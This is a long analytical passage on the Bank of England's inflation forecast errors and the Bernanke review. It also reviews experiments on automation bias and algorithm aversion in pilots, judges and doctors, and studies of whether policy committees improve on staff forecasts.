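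Staff turnover probably made matters worse. Staff who answered his survey had spent an average of about three years in their current role, and many thought changing jobs was the best way to get promoted. He noted that it is not unusual for a specialist at the Fed to have decades of experience in one area. Of the Bank's economists with doctorates, 45% reported substantial or moderate involvement in the forecast, compared with 73% of their colleagues.

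The most serious problems he found were in the software and models. The Bank had a database of several million series, but staff needed extra programs just to extract a series or draw a chart. This extra work, along with the steps they did by hand, limited the checks they could offer the committee. The Bank's system could not produce many scenarios in the time available, even simple ones that changed one assumption and held everything else constant. Staff also could not easily work out how much of an old forecast's error came from the models, the judgements or the conditioning assumptions.

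Stockton had made some of these points in 2012, when he criticised the habit of making small changes to the previous forecast and suggested that staff stay longer in their jobs. In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses from economists who follow the Bank, Aikman and Barwell quote several contributors who asked why nobody had acted sooner. Chris Giles of the Financial Times asked how the Bank's management and governance had let its modelling "get into such a mess". Jens Larsen of the consultancy Eurasia Group asked how a process with clear shortcomings could be so resistant to change.

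### Where eight points of error came from

In January 2026 Bank of England staff published the kind of analysis Bernanke had asked for, comparing the August 2021 forecast with what happened. The largest error came in the last quarter of 2022, when inflation averaged 10.8%, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast.

To measure the role of energy, they replaced the energy prices assumed in August 2021 with the actual ones and ran the forecast again. The gas price assumed for the third quarter of 2022, which came from the futures market, was 77% below the actual price in Britain. Much of the rise came before Russia invaded Ukraine. Wholesale gas prices rose by more than 600% in the year to January 2022.

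| Source of the error in late 2022 | Approximate size, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Energy prices | 4 |
| Prices of other countries' exports, with the usual effect on UK prices | Almost 1 |
| Extra effect of those export prices in this episode | 2 |
| Remainder, after allowing for higher interest rates | About 1 |
| Total | 8.2 |

The breakdown is less consistent than it looks because staff used different methods for different rows. They estimated the energy effect with a version of COMPASS that they had rebuilt since 2021 to handle energy better. The 2021 version might have given a different answer even with the correct gas prices.

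The two points in the third row are the least certain. Staff normally assume that when foreign goods become more expensive, British shops pass on only part of the increase, and slowly. This time shops seem to have passed on more of it, and faster, perhaps because almost every firm faced the increases at once and goods were scarce. Staff estimated the extra effect afterwards by looking at which prices had risen.

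Only part of the error was bad luck. Inspecting COMPASS could not have revealed the future price of gas, but about two points of the error came from underestimating how strongly British prices would respond to foreign ones. Forecasters would have made that mistake even if they had known the foreign prices in advance.

Before gas prices rose, the most useful question a committee member could have asked was how a rise would affect inflation. A member could ask this without foreseeing the rise or having access to the model's code, but someone had to be able to run the scenario. The Bank did publish energy scenarios in late 2021 and 2022, once the danger was visible.

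### Why inflation stayed high

Energy prices can't explain why inflation later exceeded the forecasts. Gas prices fell back faster than forecasters had assumed, which should have pushed inflation below the forecasts. Yet forecasts made from August 2021 onwards underestimated inflation two years ahead by almost 2 percentage points on average, and wage growth by almost 3.

Staff think second-round effects were a significant cause. Using a model that Bernanke had developed with the economist Olivier Blanchard, and that others adapted to Britain, they estimated that these effects were adding nearly one percentage point to inflation in late 2023. Another possibility is that workers and firms have changed their behaviour more permanently. For example, workers may have become less willing to accept a fall in what their pay will buy.

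By August 2023 MPC members were explaining publicly that second-round effects would take longer to fade than they had taken to emerge. The adjustments they had made to the forecast by hand reduced the errors on average, although they were still too small. (Whether the Bank's judgement improved on COMPASS run mechanically over the whole decade is a different question.)

The obvious explanation for the forecast errors, the assumption that long-run expectations stay at 2%, is less convincing after a comparison with the simple model that extrapolates inflation from its own past and includes no theory of the central bank's credibility.

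| Average amount by which inflation exceeded the forecast, 2022–25 | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Simple extrapolation | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The simple model's forecasts were just as bad two and three years ahead. Staff had estimated the model on data starting in 1997, and inflation had stayed fairly close to 2% for most of that time, so the estimates captured much the same pattern that economists had written into COMPASS. Replacing the DSGE model with a purely statistical one would not have solved the problem, because both forecasts reflected the same decades of stable inflation.

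Looking for patterns in past forecast errors could perhaps have helped sooner. Two researchers at the Bank, Kanngiesser and Willems, did this for forecasts made between 2011 and 2024. If inflation tends to exceed the forecast when forecasters correctly predict strong wage growth, they are probably underestimating the effect of wages on prices. The researchers found this pattern in forecasts two to three years ahead, and also found that forecasters had underestimated how much low unemployment raises inflation. The test needs only old forecasts and outcomes, but its results change considerably with the years included. Samples for the recent period are also tiny, and staff had only five errors for forecasts three years ahead.

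Bernanke had proposed using such results to test for groupthink. If the errors came mostly from unpredictable shocks, he reasoned, groupthink was probably not the problem. If they came from a persistent failure to correct faulty models or judgements, the Bank should pay more attention to other views. By that test, the Bank did fairly well on the peak of inflation and less well on its persistence. Members had noticed the problem and were adjusting for it, but for too long their adjustments were too small.

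### Forecasts that members did not believe

Some of the Bank's worst-looking forecasts of this period resulted from its own forecasting conventions. From 2019 until late 2022, staff assumed that energy prices would follow futures prices for the first six months of a forecast and then stay flat. In August 2022, when gas prices were at record levels, this meant assuming that they would stay extremely high for three years. The forecast also included only announced government policy, so it left out the large new help with energy bills that most people expected. Under these assumptions, the forecast showed high inflation and a long recession.

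In November the Bank changed its energy assumption to follow futures prices throughout, but it again forecast a long recession, this time mainly because financial markets expected higher interest rates than the MPC probably did. Neither recession happened on the scale forecast. Bernanke thought it almost certain that some forecasts from these years, including these two, differed from what MPC members considered most reasonable.

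The Bank printed the assumptions in its reports, so readers could find them without the code. Members also had some freedom to depart from them. For instance, they could shorten the period over which staff averaged market interest rates, but they had done so only twice since 1997. In August 2022 they also showed an alternative forecast in which energy prices fell in line with the futures market, but newspapers still reported the central one.

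This makes the Bank's forecasts harder to score. When a committee publishes a number it doesn't believe, the error partly reflects the convention that produced the number, so it is a weaker measure of how well the members understood the economy.

### Nearly everybody else was wrong too

Bernanke compared the Bank with six other central banks and found it in the middle of the group. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) of their one-year-ahead inflation forecasts, in percentage points. He left the US Federal Reserve out of these figures because it publishes comparable forecasts only once a year.

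| Forecaster | 2015–19 | 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's Riksbank | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Norway's Norges Bank | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Private forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |

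The central banks of New Zealand and Norway built their forecasts around DSGE models similar to COMPASS, while Canada's used a looser model like FRB/US. Canada's forecast errors were a third smaller than Britain's, but Canada was also less exposed to the European gas market, so the table can't show which type of model was better.

The comparison with private forecasters is fairer because they were predicting the same thing as the Bank. Their one-year-ahead errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's, so averaging the two sets of forecasts would have barely improved accuracy, and an MPC member who consulted private forecasts would have found no more warning in them than Plosser did at the Fed in 2007.

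Bernanke concluded that there was little basis for singling out the Bank for criticism. That is a reasonable defence of the Bank's staff but a weaker one of the methods, as he acknowledged in saying that any deficiencies behind the errors were common to central banks generally.

### The decisions outside Bernanke's remit

The Court had asked for a review that looked forward "rather than an ex-post review of policy decisions". Bernanke included a brief comparison of interest rates at the seven central banks. He said that, with hindsight, all of them had been slow to raise rates, and that the Bank of England had started after the central banks of New Zealand and Norway but before the other four. He said he was not judging whether any of them had been right.

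Some critics thought he had therefore missed the main question. Aikman and Barwell quote an unnamed distinguished economist who attributed the jump in inflation to judgements about the state of the economy and about quantitative easing, the Bank's purchases of bonds to hold down long-term interest rates, and not at all to how the Bank presented its forecasts. Whatever format the forecasts had taken, the economist argued, "those judgements would have driven policy decisions". Robert Wood, of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, called the review a huge missed opportunity and wanted closer scrutiny from Parliament. The Economics Observatory, a website where academics explain economic questions, said the missed forecast had left monetary policy "well behind the curve".

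The unnamed economist has a point about August 2021. MPC members already expected inflation to reach twice its target, but they kept the interest rate at 0.1% and went on buying bonds because they expected the pressure on prices to pass. The forecast showed inflation returning to 2% if the rate rose as financial markets expected, by less than half a percentage point over the forecast period. The decision depended on the second and third years of the forecast, where its tendency to return inflation to target mattered most. Between December 2021 and the summer of 2023, the MPC raised the rate by 5.15 percentage points.

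Some committee members objected at the time. Andy Haldane, then the Bank's chief economist, voted in May and June 2021 to stop buying bonds sooner, and Michael Saunders did the same in August. In November Saunders and Dave Ramsden voted to raise the rate, but the majority waited another month. Tightening earlier would probably have made little difference to peak inflation, because so much of it came from abroad, but it might have restrained the second-round effects. Neither Bernanke nor the Bank's own staff have tried to estimate by how much. The 2026 evaluation warns against concluding from the forecast errors that members set policy wrongly on the information they had, but it was written by staff who work for those members and are not well placed to say otherwise.

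### The European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve

At the European Central Bank (ECB), staff produce the forecast with little or no input from the policymakers. The bank publishes it without the policymakers' formal approval, and they assess the risks themselves. This keeps the staff's view separate from the committee's, as Stockton had suggested for the Bank of England, but it did not make the forecast more accurate. In December 2021 staff at the ECB and the national central banks projected inflation of 3.2% for 2022, but it reached 8.4%.

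Like the Bank of England, the ECB has published explanations of its errors. In articles in its *Economic Bulletin* in 2022 and 2023, its economists attributed much of the initial error to energy prices, which rose far beyond what futures markets had implied. As the months passed they gave more weight to how quickly firms passed on higher costs. The explanations are therefore similar, and so is the order in which the problems appeared. (The ECB has since added a machine-learning model of inflation to its tools.)

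The Fed's error is better known because of the word "transitory", which the FOMC used in April 2021 to describe the factors it thought were largely behind the rise in American inflation. In June its members and the other Reserve Bank presidents submitted their own projections, and the median was for inflation to fall to 2.1% by the end of 2022. The actual rate was almost 6%. On 30 November 2021 Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, told senators that it was time to retire the word, and the committee first raised its rate the following March.

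America's inflation had some of the same causes as Britain's, but America was less exposed to the price of European gas and had given households much larger payments during the pandemic. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, had warned in February 2021 that so much government spending could set off inflation. Bernanke and Blanchard later traced most of the early surge to energy, food and shortages of goods such as cars. They found that the tight labour market contributed little at first and more as time went on. If they are right, the Fed was reasonable to expect part of the rise to fade, but it misjudged how long that would take and what would follow.

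As of December 2026, outsiders cannot tell how the committee handled its staff's forecast. The published minutes summarise the forecast, and according to those from 2021, staff expected the rise in inflation to be transitory. The Fed withholds the forecast figures, the alternative scenarios and the transcripts for about five years. It normally releases a whole year's documents at once, so those for 2021 should appear in early 2027 and those for 2022 a year later. Until then, nobody outside can know whether anyone asked a question as good as the one Evans asked in December 2007, or how large the staff's manual adjustments were. The committee participants' own projections are public but anonymous, and Bernanke says the staff forecast usually influences them strongly.

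The MPC's transcripts take about eight years, so the discussions of August 2021 should become public around 2030.

### What the Bank changed

On the day Bernanke's review came out, the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve of his recommendations. It admitted that during the recent shocks it had struggled to balance models and human judgement well in the central forecast. It also said its approach had worked well while shocks were small, but that putting less weight on a single projection might work better when they were large.

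Several of the changes it has made since then resemble suggestions from 2012.

| Stockton's suggestion, 2012 | The Bank's answer, 2013 | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the MPC a staff forecast | No | Staff propose the central forecast |
| Publish members' own forecasts | No | Members explain their own views in the minutes |
| Publish a vote on the forecast | No | A majority has to consider it a reasonable baseline |
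| Publish alternative scenarios | Yes | Two in 2015, several in 2021–22, more systematic use since the review |
| Examine forecast errors more thoroughly | Yes | A full evaluation in January 2026, with more to follow |

The third row matters most for dissent, because a member can accept a baseline as a starting point and still expect a different outcome. Members who disagreed with the old "best collective judgement" still appeared to share it.

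Staff also revised their models. Since February 2025 they have used a version of COMPASS with a better treatment of energy. They have built a new model of foreign export prices, and in the models used to compare policy options, interest rates now affect the economy sooner. They review the economy's productive capacity more than once a year. They have also developed models in which large shocks have disproportionate effects, which COMPASS can't represent because it is linear. The treatment of wages is still weak, and staff name the link between wages and prices as a priority for further work.

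The judgements in the Bank's forecasts are still not easy to see, despite better forecasting systems. Taylor found partly hidden demand shocks in forecasts from 2025 and early 2026, after the Bank had accepted the review.

Bernanke wanted scenarios to replace the Bank's fan charts, which use widening bands around the central forecast to show the range of outcomes the committee considers possible. He found that members adjusted the bands with little or no explicit basis in data. Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, replied that choosing a few scenarios from a huge number of possible ones is surely even more arbitrary. Ben Nabarro, an economist at Citi, worried that a range of scenarios would make it easier for members to "duck" the main strategic questions.

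David Aikman raised the problem that scenarios are harder to audit than fan charts. With a fan chart, a reader could wait a few years and check whether inflation had stayed inside the bands about as often as the Bank said it would. A scenario describes what would happen under a particular condition, and that condition usually isn't met, so there is usually no outcome to check it against. The evaluation the Bank published with its code in January 2026 scores the central forecasts but not the scenarios, even though members are now supposed to give scenarios more weight.

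## Experiments on automation bias in individuals and groups

Minutes and transcripts can show that a committee followed a bad forecast, but they seldom show whether members deferred to it or weighed the evidence and agreed. Experimenters can distinguish the two by building an aid that is wrong at chosen moments, providing correct information alongside it, and counting how often people follow the aid anyway. Psychologists did this with simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and medical researchers now do it with doctors and language models.

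### The simulated cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that told them what to do. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They concentrated mostly on using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map.

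Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught its errors by checking the screen.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
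|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid says nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, and students without it missed only 0.2 of the same six. The aided students also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (The unaided students had no instructions to follow, so they score six in the third row by default.)

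Over the whole session, the aided students did better than the unaided ones. They gave about eleven more correct responses when the aid was right and about six fewer when it failed. The abstract of the journal article reports that the unaided students outperformed the others, which is true of the events where the aid failed.

Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. If the students had kept deferring to it as they did, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. A committee faces the same problem if it keeps giving a forecast the same weight after the model has deteriorated.

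### Why people follow a faulty aid

One explanation is that people check less when a machine is checking for them. Another is that they look at the gauge, see that it doesn't match the computer, and still follow the computer because they think it is more reliable. A third is that they are busy with another task, in this case the joystick.

Skitka's questionnaire is evidence against a simple version of the second explanation. The students followed the aid even though they underrated it, estimating that it was right about 82% of the time when it was actually right 94% of the time. Those who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). They answered after the session, though, so some may have been explaining away a poor performance.

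Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the explanations together in a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had usually studied complacency, which is failing to monitor an automated system closely enough, separately from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. People may miss an event because they never look at the gauge, or follow a wrong instruction because they look at the gauge without taking in what it shows. Trust in the aid matters in this account because it affects where people direct their attention.

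People may also misremember what they checked. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran similar tests on professional pilots who flew with modern computerised instruments. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there. A committee member's later account of why a forecast seemed sound deserves some caution for the same reason.

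### Does a second person help?

In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students worked alone in a simulated cockpit and another 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped to watch for events while doing multiplication sums, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone on either measure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the result in 2000.

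If the two students had missed events independently, pairs should have done much better. When each person misses three events in ten, both would miss only about one in ten, or roughly 0.6 of the six. The students may have looked away at the same moments, or each may have relaxed because the other was there, which psychologists call social loafing. Doing the sums may also have left the co-pilot too busy to check much. A parallel NASA study found that pairs of professional pilots made these errors too, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

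Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, set a task closer to a committee's, because groups had to agree on a prediction. They recruited 326 online workers, showed them profiles of criminal defendants from Florida, and asked them to predict whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Everyone also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used for this purpose. Ninety-three people worked alone, and 92 groups of two or three discussed each case by text chat until they agreed.

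| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the program more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The small difference in accuracy between them could easily be due to chance. COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases in the pool, so following its wrong advice largely cancelled the groups' gains from following its correct advice. With a program that was right nine times in ten, the same behavior would have made the groups about ten percentage points more accurate than the individuals.

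The chat logs suggest how this happened. Some groups opened with the program's prediction and spent the discussion arguing for or against it. Others used it to break a deadlock, as when one participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

A committee that has to agree on one number faces the same temptation to use the staff's number as a tiebreaker, since it is already available. SAGE had to give ministers a single consensus view, and until recently the MPC had to settle on a "best collective judgement". MPC members have never needed such a tiebreaker for the interest rate itself, because each votes separately.

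Chiang and her co-authors – no recruiter of juries would be surprised – also found that the make-up of the group mattered.

 

Before the main task, each participant judged a set of cases alone, which showed how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge swayed them. Groups whose members differed more in how much these factors swayed them relied less on COMPAS, but were no more accurate. Individuals were 14 points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, but discussion in groups narrowed the gap to under two points.

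These participants were strangers typing to one another for a bonus of 40 cents per correct answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people who have worked together for years. Even so, the two experiments together give little support to the idea that adding members alone protects a committee from a bad forecast.

### Accountability, training and warnings

Mosier and colleagues tried to reduce automation bias by making some of their pilots accountable, but those pilots performed about the same as the others. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

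In the experiment with pairs, Skitka told some students that they could check the aid against the gauges and others that they must. Skitka warned a third group about automation bias, explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.8 |
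| You must check the aid | 3.3 |
| You must check it, and here are the errors people make | 2.6 |

Only the third kind of training made a significant difference, and the "Verify" prompt made none. Even the best-trained students followed more than two wrong instructions out of six. Nothing reduced the number of missed events, probably because people can check a wrong instruction but have nothing to check when the system gives none.

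*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research which found that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system, but reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. Economic forecasts seldom meet that condition. A committee member can spend ten minutes reading the staff's explanation of why inflation will fall, but might need weeks to test it. Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance.

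### Doctors and wrong advice from AI

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that predates most work on language models. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

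A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested automation bias in doctors using ChatGPT. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half had access to GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half to a version with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors did not have to consult the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

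Doctors with the flawed version scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, so the course did not fully protect them from flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, and no group working without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that does suggest this, because wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below its baseline.

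Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used real errors instead of planted ones. They built a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries answered each question alone, read the system's answer and sources, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

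The citations made a large difference to which errors the physicians caught. When a physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so some may have accepted the system's answer first and then read the source generously. Still, the result should worry anyone who expects citations to make advice safe, because a wrong answer is harder to reject when it comes with a plausible source.

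In an experiment with pathology professionals, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants under time pressure gave the AI's estimate more weight in their final answer. Those with more experience, or more confidence in their first judgement, gave it less weight.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it. This shows that the doctors were not simply pasting in its output. But the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's advice, so the trial is weaker evidence of how doctors respond when the advice is wrong.

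### When people abandon an algorithm

Other experiments find the opposite problem, that people rely on models too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, then had everyone choose whether to stake their bonus on the model or on a human forecaster. People who had watched the model and seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They seemed to tolerate a person's errors more readily than a model's.

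Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic find some aversion to algorithms, and that highly trained experts show it most strongly. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial of GPT-4, may show this aversion in doctors. Doctors with access to the model scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access therefore missed most of the model's advantage. Some may have distrusted it, and others may not have known how to ask it useful questions.

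Later results are somewhat better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors performed better whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. But doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

Over-reliance and aversion tend to appear under different conditions. Dietvorst and his co-authors found aversion when they showed people the model's errors and then made them choose openly between two forecasters. The flight students, who over-relied on their aid, had it already running in front of them, a joystick to attend to, and little reason to stop and ask whether they trusted it. Following the aid was easier than checking it. Confidence matters too, because experts who already have a firm answer are less likely to follow a machine's advice, whether it is good or bad.

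Seeing a model make errors does not always deter people from following it. Chiang's participants had watched COMPAS get three of eight practice cases wrong, yet the groups still followed it 73% of the time. They had also just seen for themselves how hard the cases were.

The same people can trust a system too little in some cases and too much in others. The physicians in Chanda's study failed to adopt the system's answer in 36% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and abandoned their own answer in 35% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. A general instruction to trust the system more, or less, would have reduced one figure and probably raised the other.

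Forecasting committees face the second danger after a very public failure. The Bank of England's forecasts of inflation were badly wrong in 2022, but one year ahead they were still much better than simple extrapolation. A member who had stopped listening to the staff forecast at that point would have been reacting to the size of its errors without asking whether the alternative was any better. (Whether experts who depart from a model usually improve on it is a separate question, which field records answer better than these experiments do.)

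### From the cockpit to the committee room

None of these experiments used central bankers or government scientific advisers, and their tasks differ from a committee's in several ways.

| | Flight task | Pakistani trial | Monetary Policy Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About ten seconds for a gauge | 75 minutes for six cases | Three to four weeks with the staff forecast |
| Help | None, or one partner | Reference works and ChatGPT | Professional staff and eight colleagues |
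| Correct answer | On the screen | Known to the examiners | Unknown to everyone |
| Number of decisions | 100 in just over an hour | Six | Four forecasts a year |

The third row shows the most important difference. Skitka could call a response an error of commission because the gauge was right and the student ignored it, but committees have no such gauge. The MPC members who outvoted Blanchflower in August 2008 turned out to be wrong, but they could have reached their view by weighing conflicting evidence, without deferring to anything.

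Errors of omission are a closer but still imperfect match. The Fed's main model left out banks, much as the aid left out six events, but the FOMC knew about the gap, whereas the flight students had no warning about the particular events they missed.

Divided attention probably explains less in a committee that meets about every six weeks and has staff to do the checking, but it may explain more in an emergency. SAGE's advisers had a weekend in March 2020, and the pathology experiment suggests that people in a hurry rely more on the numbers they are given.

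Offloading responsibility seems more likely to carry over. Once members have signed off a forecast, staff can treat it as the committee's responsibility, while members can still hold staff responsible for the details. Each side then has a reason to assume that the other has checked the forecast, which is roughly the position of Skitka's pilots and co-pilots.

Committees also have far less chance to learn from experience. A flight student could have noticed within minutes that the aid and the gauges sometimes disagreed. An MPC member who serves a single three-year term sees twelve forecasts, and by the end of the term can compare only about eight of them with actual inflation a year later.

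## When experts override a model, do results improve?

A single MPC member sees too few outcomes to learn whether departing from the staff forecast is wise. Economists have therefore pooled the forecasts of whole committees over many years. Researchers in business and criminal justice have studied people who override a model thousands of times.

### The Romers' test

Twice a year, FOMC members and the other Reserve Bank presidents submitted their own forecasts, which the Fed published as a range. They had the Greenbook in front of them when they did so. In 2008 Christina and David Romer, economists at Berkeley, asked whether the committee's numbers were any better than the staff's. They took the middle of each published range, going back to 1979, and fitted an equation:

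outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × FOMC forecast

If the committee had added useful information, c would have been above zero. For both inflation and unemployment, b and c were about 1 and 0, respectively.

With b at 1 − c, the equation becomes

outcome − staff forecast = a + c × (FOMC forecast − staff forecast)

Suppose staff forecast inflation of 3% and the committee forecast 3.4%. Leaving aside the constant a, the best prediction would be 3.2% if c were 0.5, and 3% if c were zero. The Romers' result therefore means that the direction in which the committee departed from the staff's forecast was almost no help in predicting where inflation would end up. The committee's forecasts also had larger squared errors on average.

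On average, the committee forecast inflation 0.13 percentage points higher than the staff did, and unemployment 0.06 points lower. These gaps were small, but they seem to have affected policy. When the committee expected more inflation than the staff did, it tended to set a higher interest rate than the Greenbook alone would explain. The Romers concluded that staff should present policy options with a forecast for each, and that the committee's job should be "to choose among the suggested alternatives, not to debate the likely outcome".

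Two forecasts a year are limited evidence for such a radical proposal. Christina Romer told the Minneapolis Fed's magazine that the study was "our first pass at this topic" and that the data were limited. The Romers also did not test whether experts improve on a model, because the staff forecast is itself largely judgement. They compared two groups of experts, one of which had read the other's work.

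### Forecasts of what could go wrong

The best-known reply is Ellison and Sargent's *A defence of the FOMC* (2009), which accepts the Romers' numbers but argues that the committee's published forecasts describe the bad cases it is guarding against, rather than the most likely outcome. In this account, the committee's members suspect that the staff's model is wrong in some way they can't identify, and they want a policy that would still work tolerably well if it is.

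Ellison and Sargent treat the committee's decision as a game against an imaginary opponent. The committee chooses an interest rate, and the opponent then chooses the model errors that would do that policy the most damage. Larger errors carry larger penalties for the opponent, so the committee prepares for plausible mistakes and ignores absurd ones. A high penalty represents a committee that trusts the model. The staff forecast is what the model predicts without the opponent's errors, and the FOMC forecast is what it predicts with them.

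They then generated artificial data from this setup and ran the Romers' regression on it.

| Artificial data | Weight on staff forecast | Weight on FOMC forecast | Mean squared error, staff | Mean squared error, FOMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.22 | −0.16 | 3.36 | 4.26 |
| Unemployment | 1.02 | −0.15 | 2.80 | 3.34 |

The simulated committee uses the staff's information well but still fails the test in the Romers' regression, so the regression can't distinguish a committee that adds noise from a careful one.

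It is unclear whether the real FOMC was being careful, because it forecast lower unemployment than the staff did, and a bad case would normally have higher unemployment. Ellison and Sargent answer that in their model, low unemployment together with high inflation is a sign of large swings later. But to match the average gaps between the committee's and the staff's forecasts of inflation and unemployment, they had to assume a committee that almost completely trusts the model's account of how the economy moves and distrusts its estimate of where the economy is now. They also gave the committee an unemployment target of one-fifth of the sustainable rate, or about 1.2% when the sustainable rate is 6%. They concede that it is open to debate whether anyone at the Fed sees the job this way.

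The defence also makes a committee's forecasts impossible to score, because if they are worst cases, any miss might just reflect caution. Vincent Reinhart, a former Fed official whom Ellison and Sargent quote, gave a simpler defence. He said policymakers "can be bad forecasters and good policymakers" if their differing views inform the decision.

### A model that beat the committee

The Romers' result did not hold in later data. *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel, 2018) found that policymakers had improved on the staff forecast in more recent years, especially when the economy was weak or uncertain.

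Part of the reason may be that the staff forecast had become easier to beat. Ortiz and Rodrigo compared the staff's forecasts of growth over the following year with the consensus of outside forecasters. From the end of 2008 to early 2021, the staff's typical error was 2.18 percentage points and the consensus's was 1.71. If the comparison stops before most of the pandemic, the errors are 1.64 and 1.50. A committee that took the Romers' advice in 2008 would therefore have committed itself to a forecast that was about to become less accurate than the consensus, which any member could look up.

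Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) compares the New York Fed's DSGE model with the median forecast of FOMC participants from 2011 to early 2016. The model forecast growth much more accurately than the committee, most clearly at longer horizons. It was less accurate on inflation up to two years ahead, but more accurate three years ahead. Its builders recorded the forecasts at the time, so they could not have tuned the model afterwards to fit the outcome.

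In 2011 the members projected growth of more than 4%, a reasonable mistake because America had rebounded quickly from earlier deep recessions. The DSGE model predicted a slow recovery because it included a credit market and attributed the recession to financial shocks, whose effects last for years in the model. When the researchers removed the credit market from a simpler version of the model, its growth forecasts became much less accurate. That version attributed the slump to a series of temporary shocks, so it kept forecasting a rebound that didn't happen.

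A June 2011 memo to the FOMC included the model's forecast and the explanation that headwinds from the financial crisis were driving it. The committee therefore had the better growth forecast and the correct reason for it, but its median member still expected a faster recovery. However, the comparison covers only five years and one recovery, and it was written by the people who built the model. On growth, the model only matched the private forecasters in the Blue Chip survey, so its advantage over the committee was due as much to the committee's unusually poor forecasts as to the model's accuracy.

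### The Bank of England with and without COMPASS's minders

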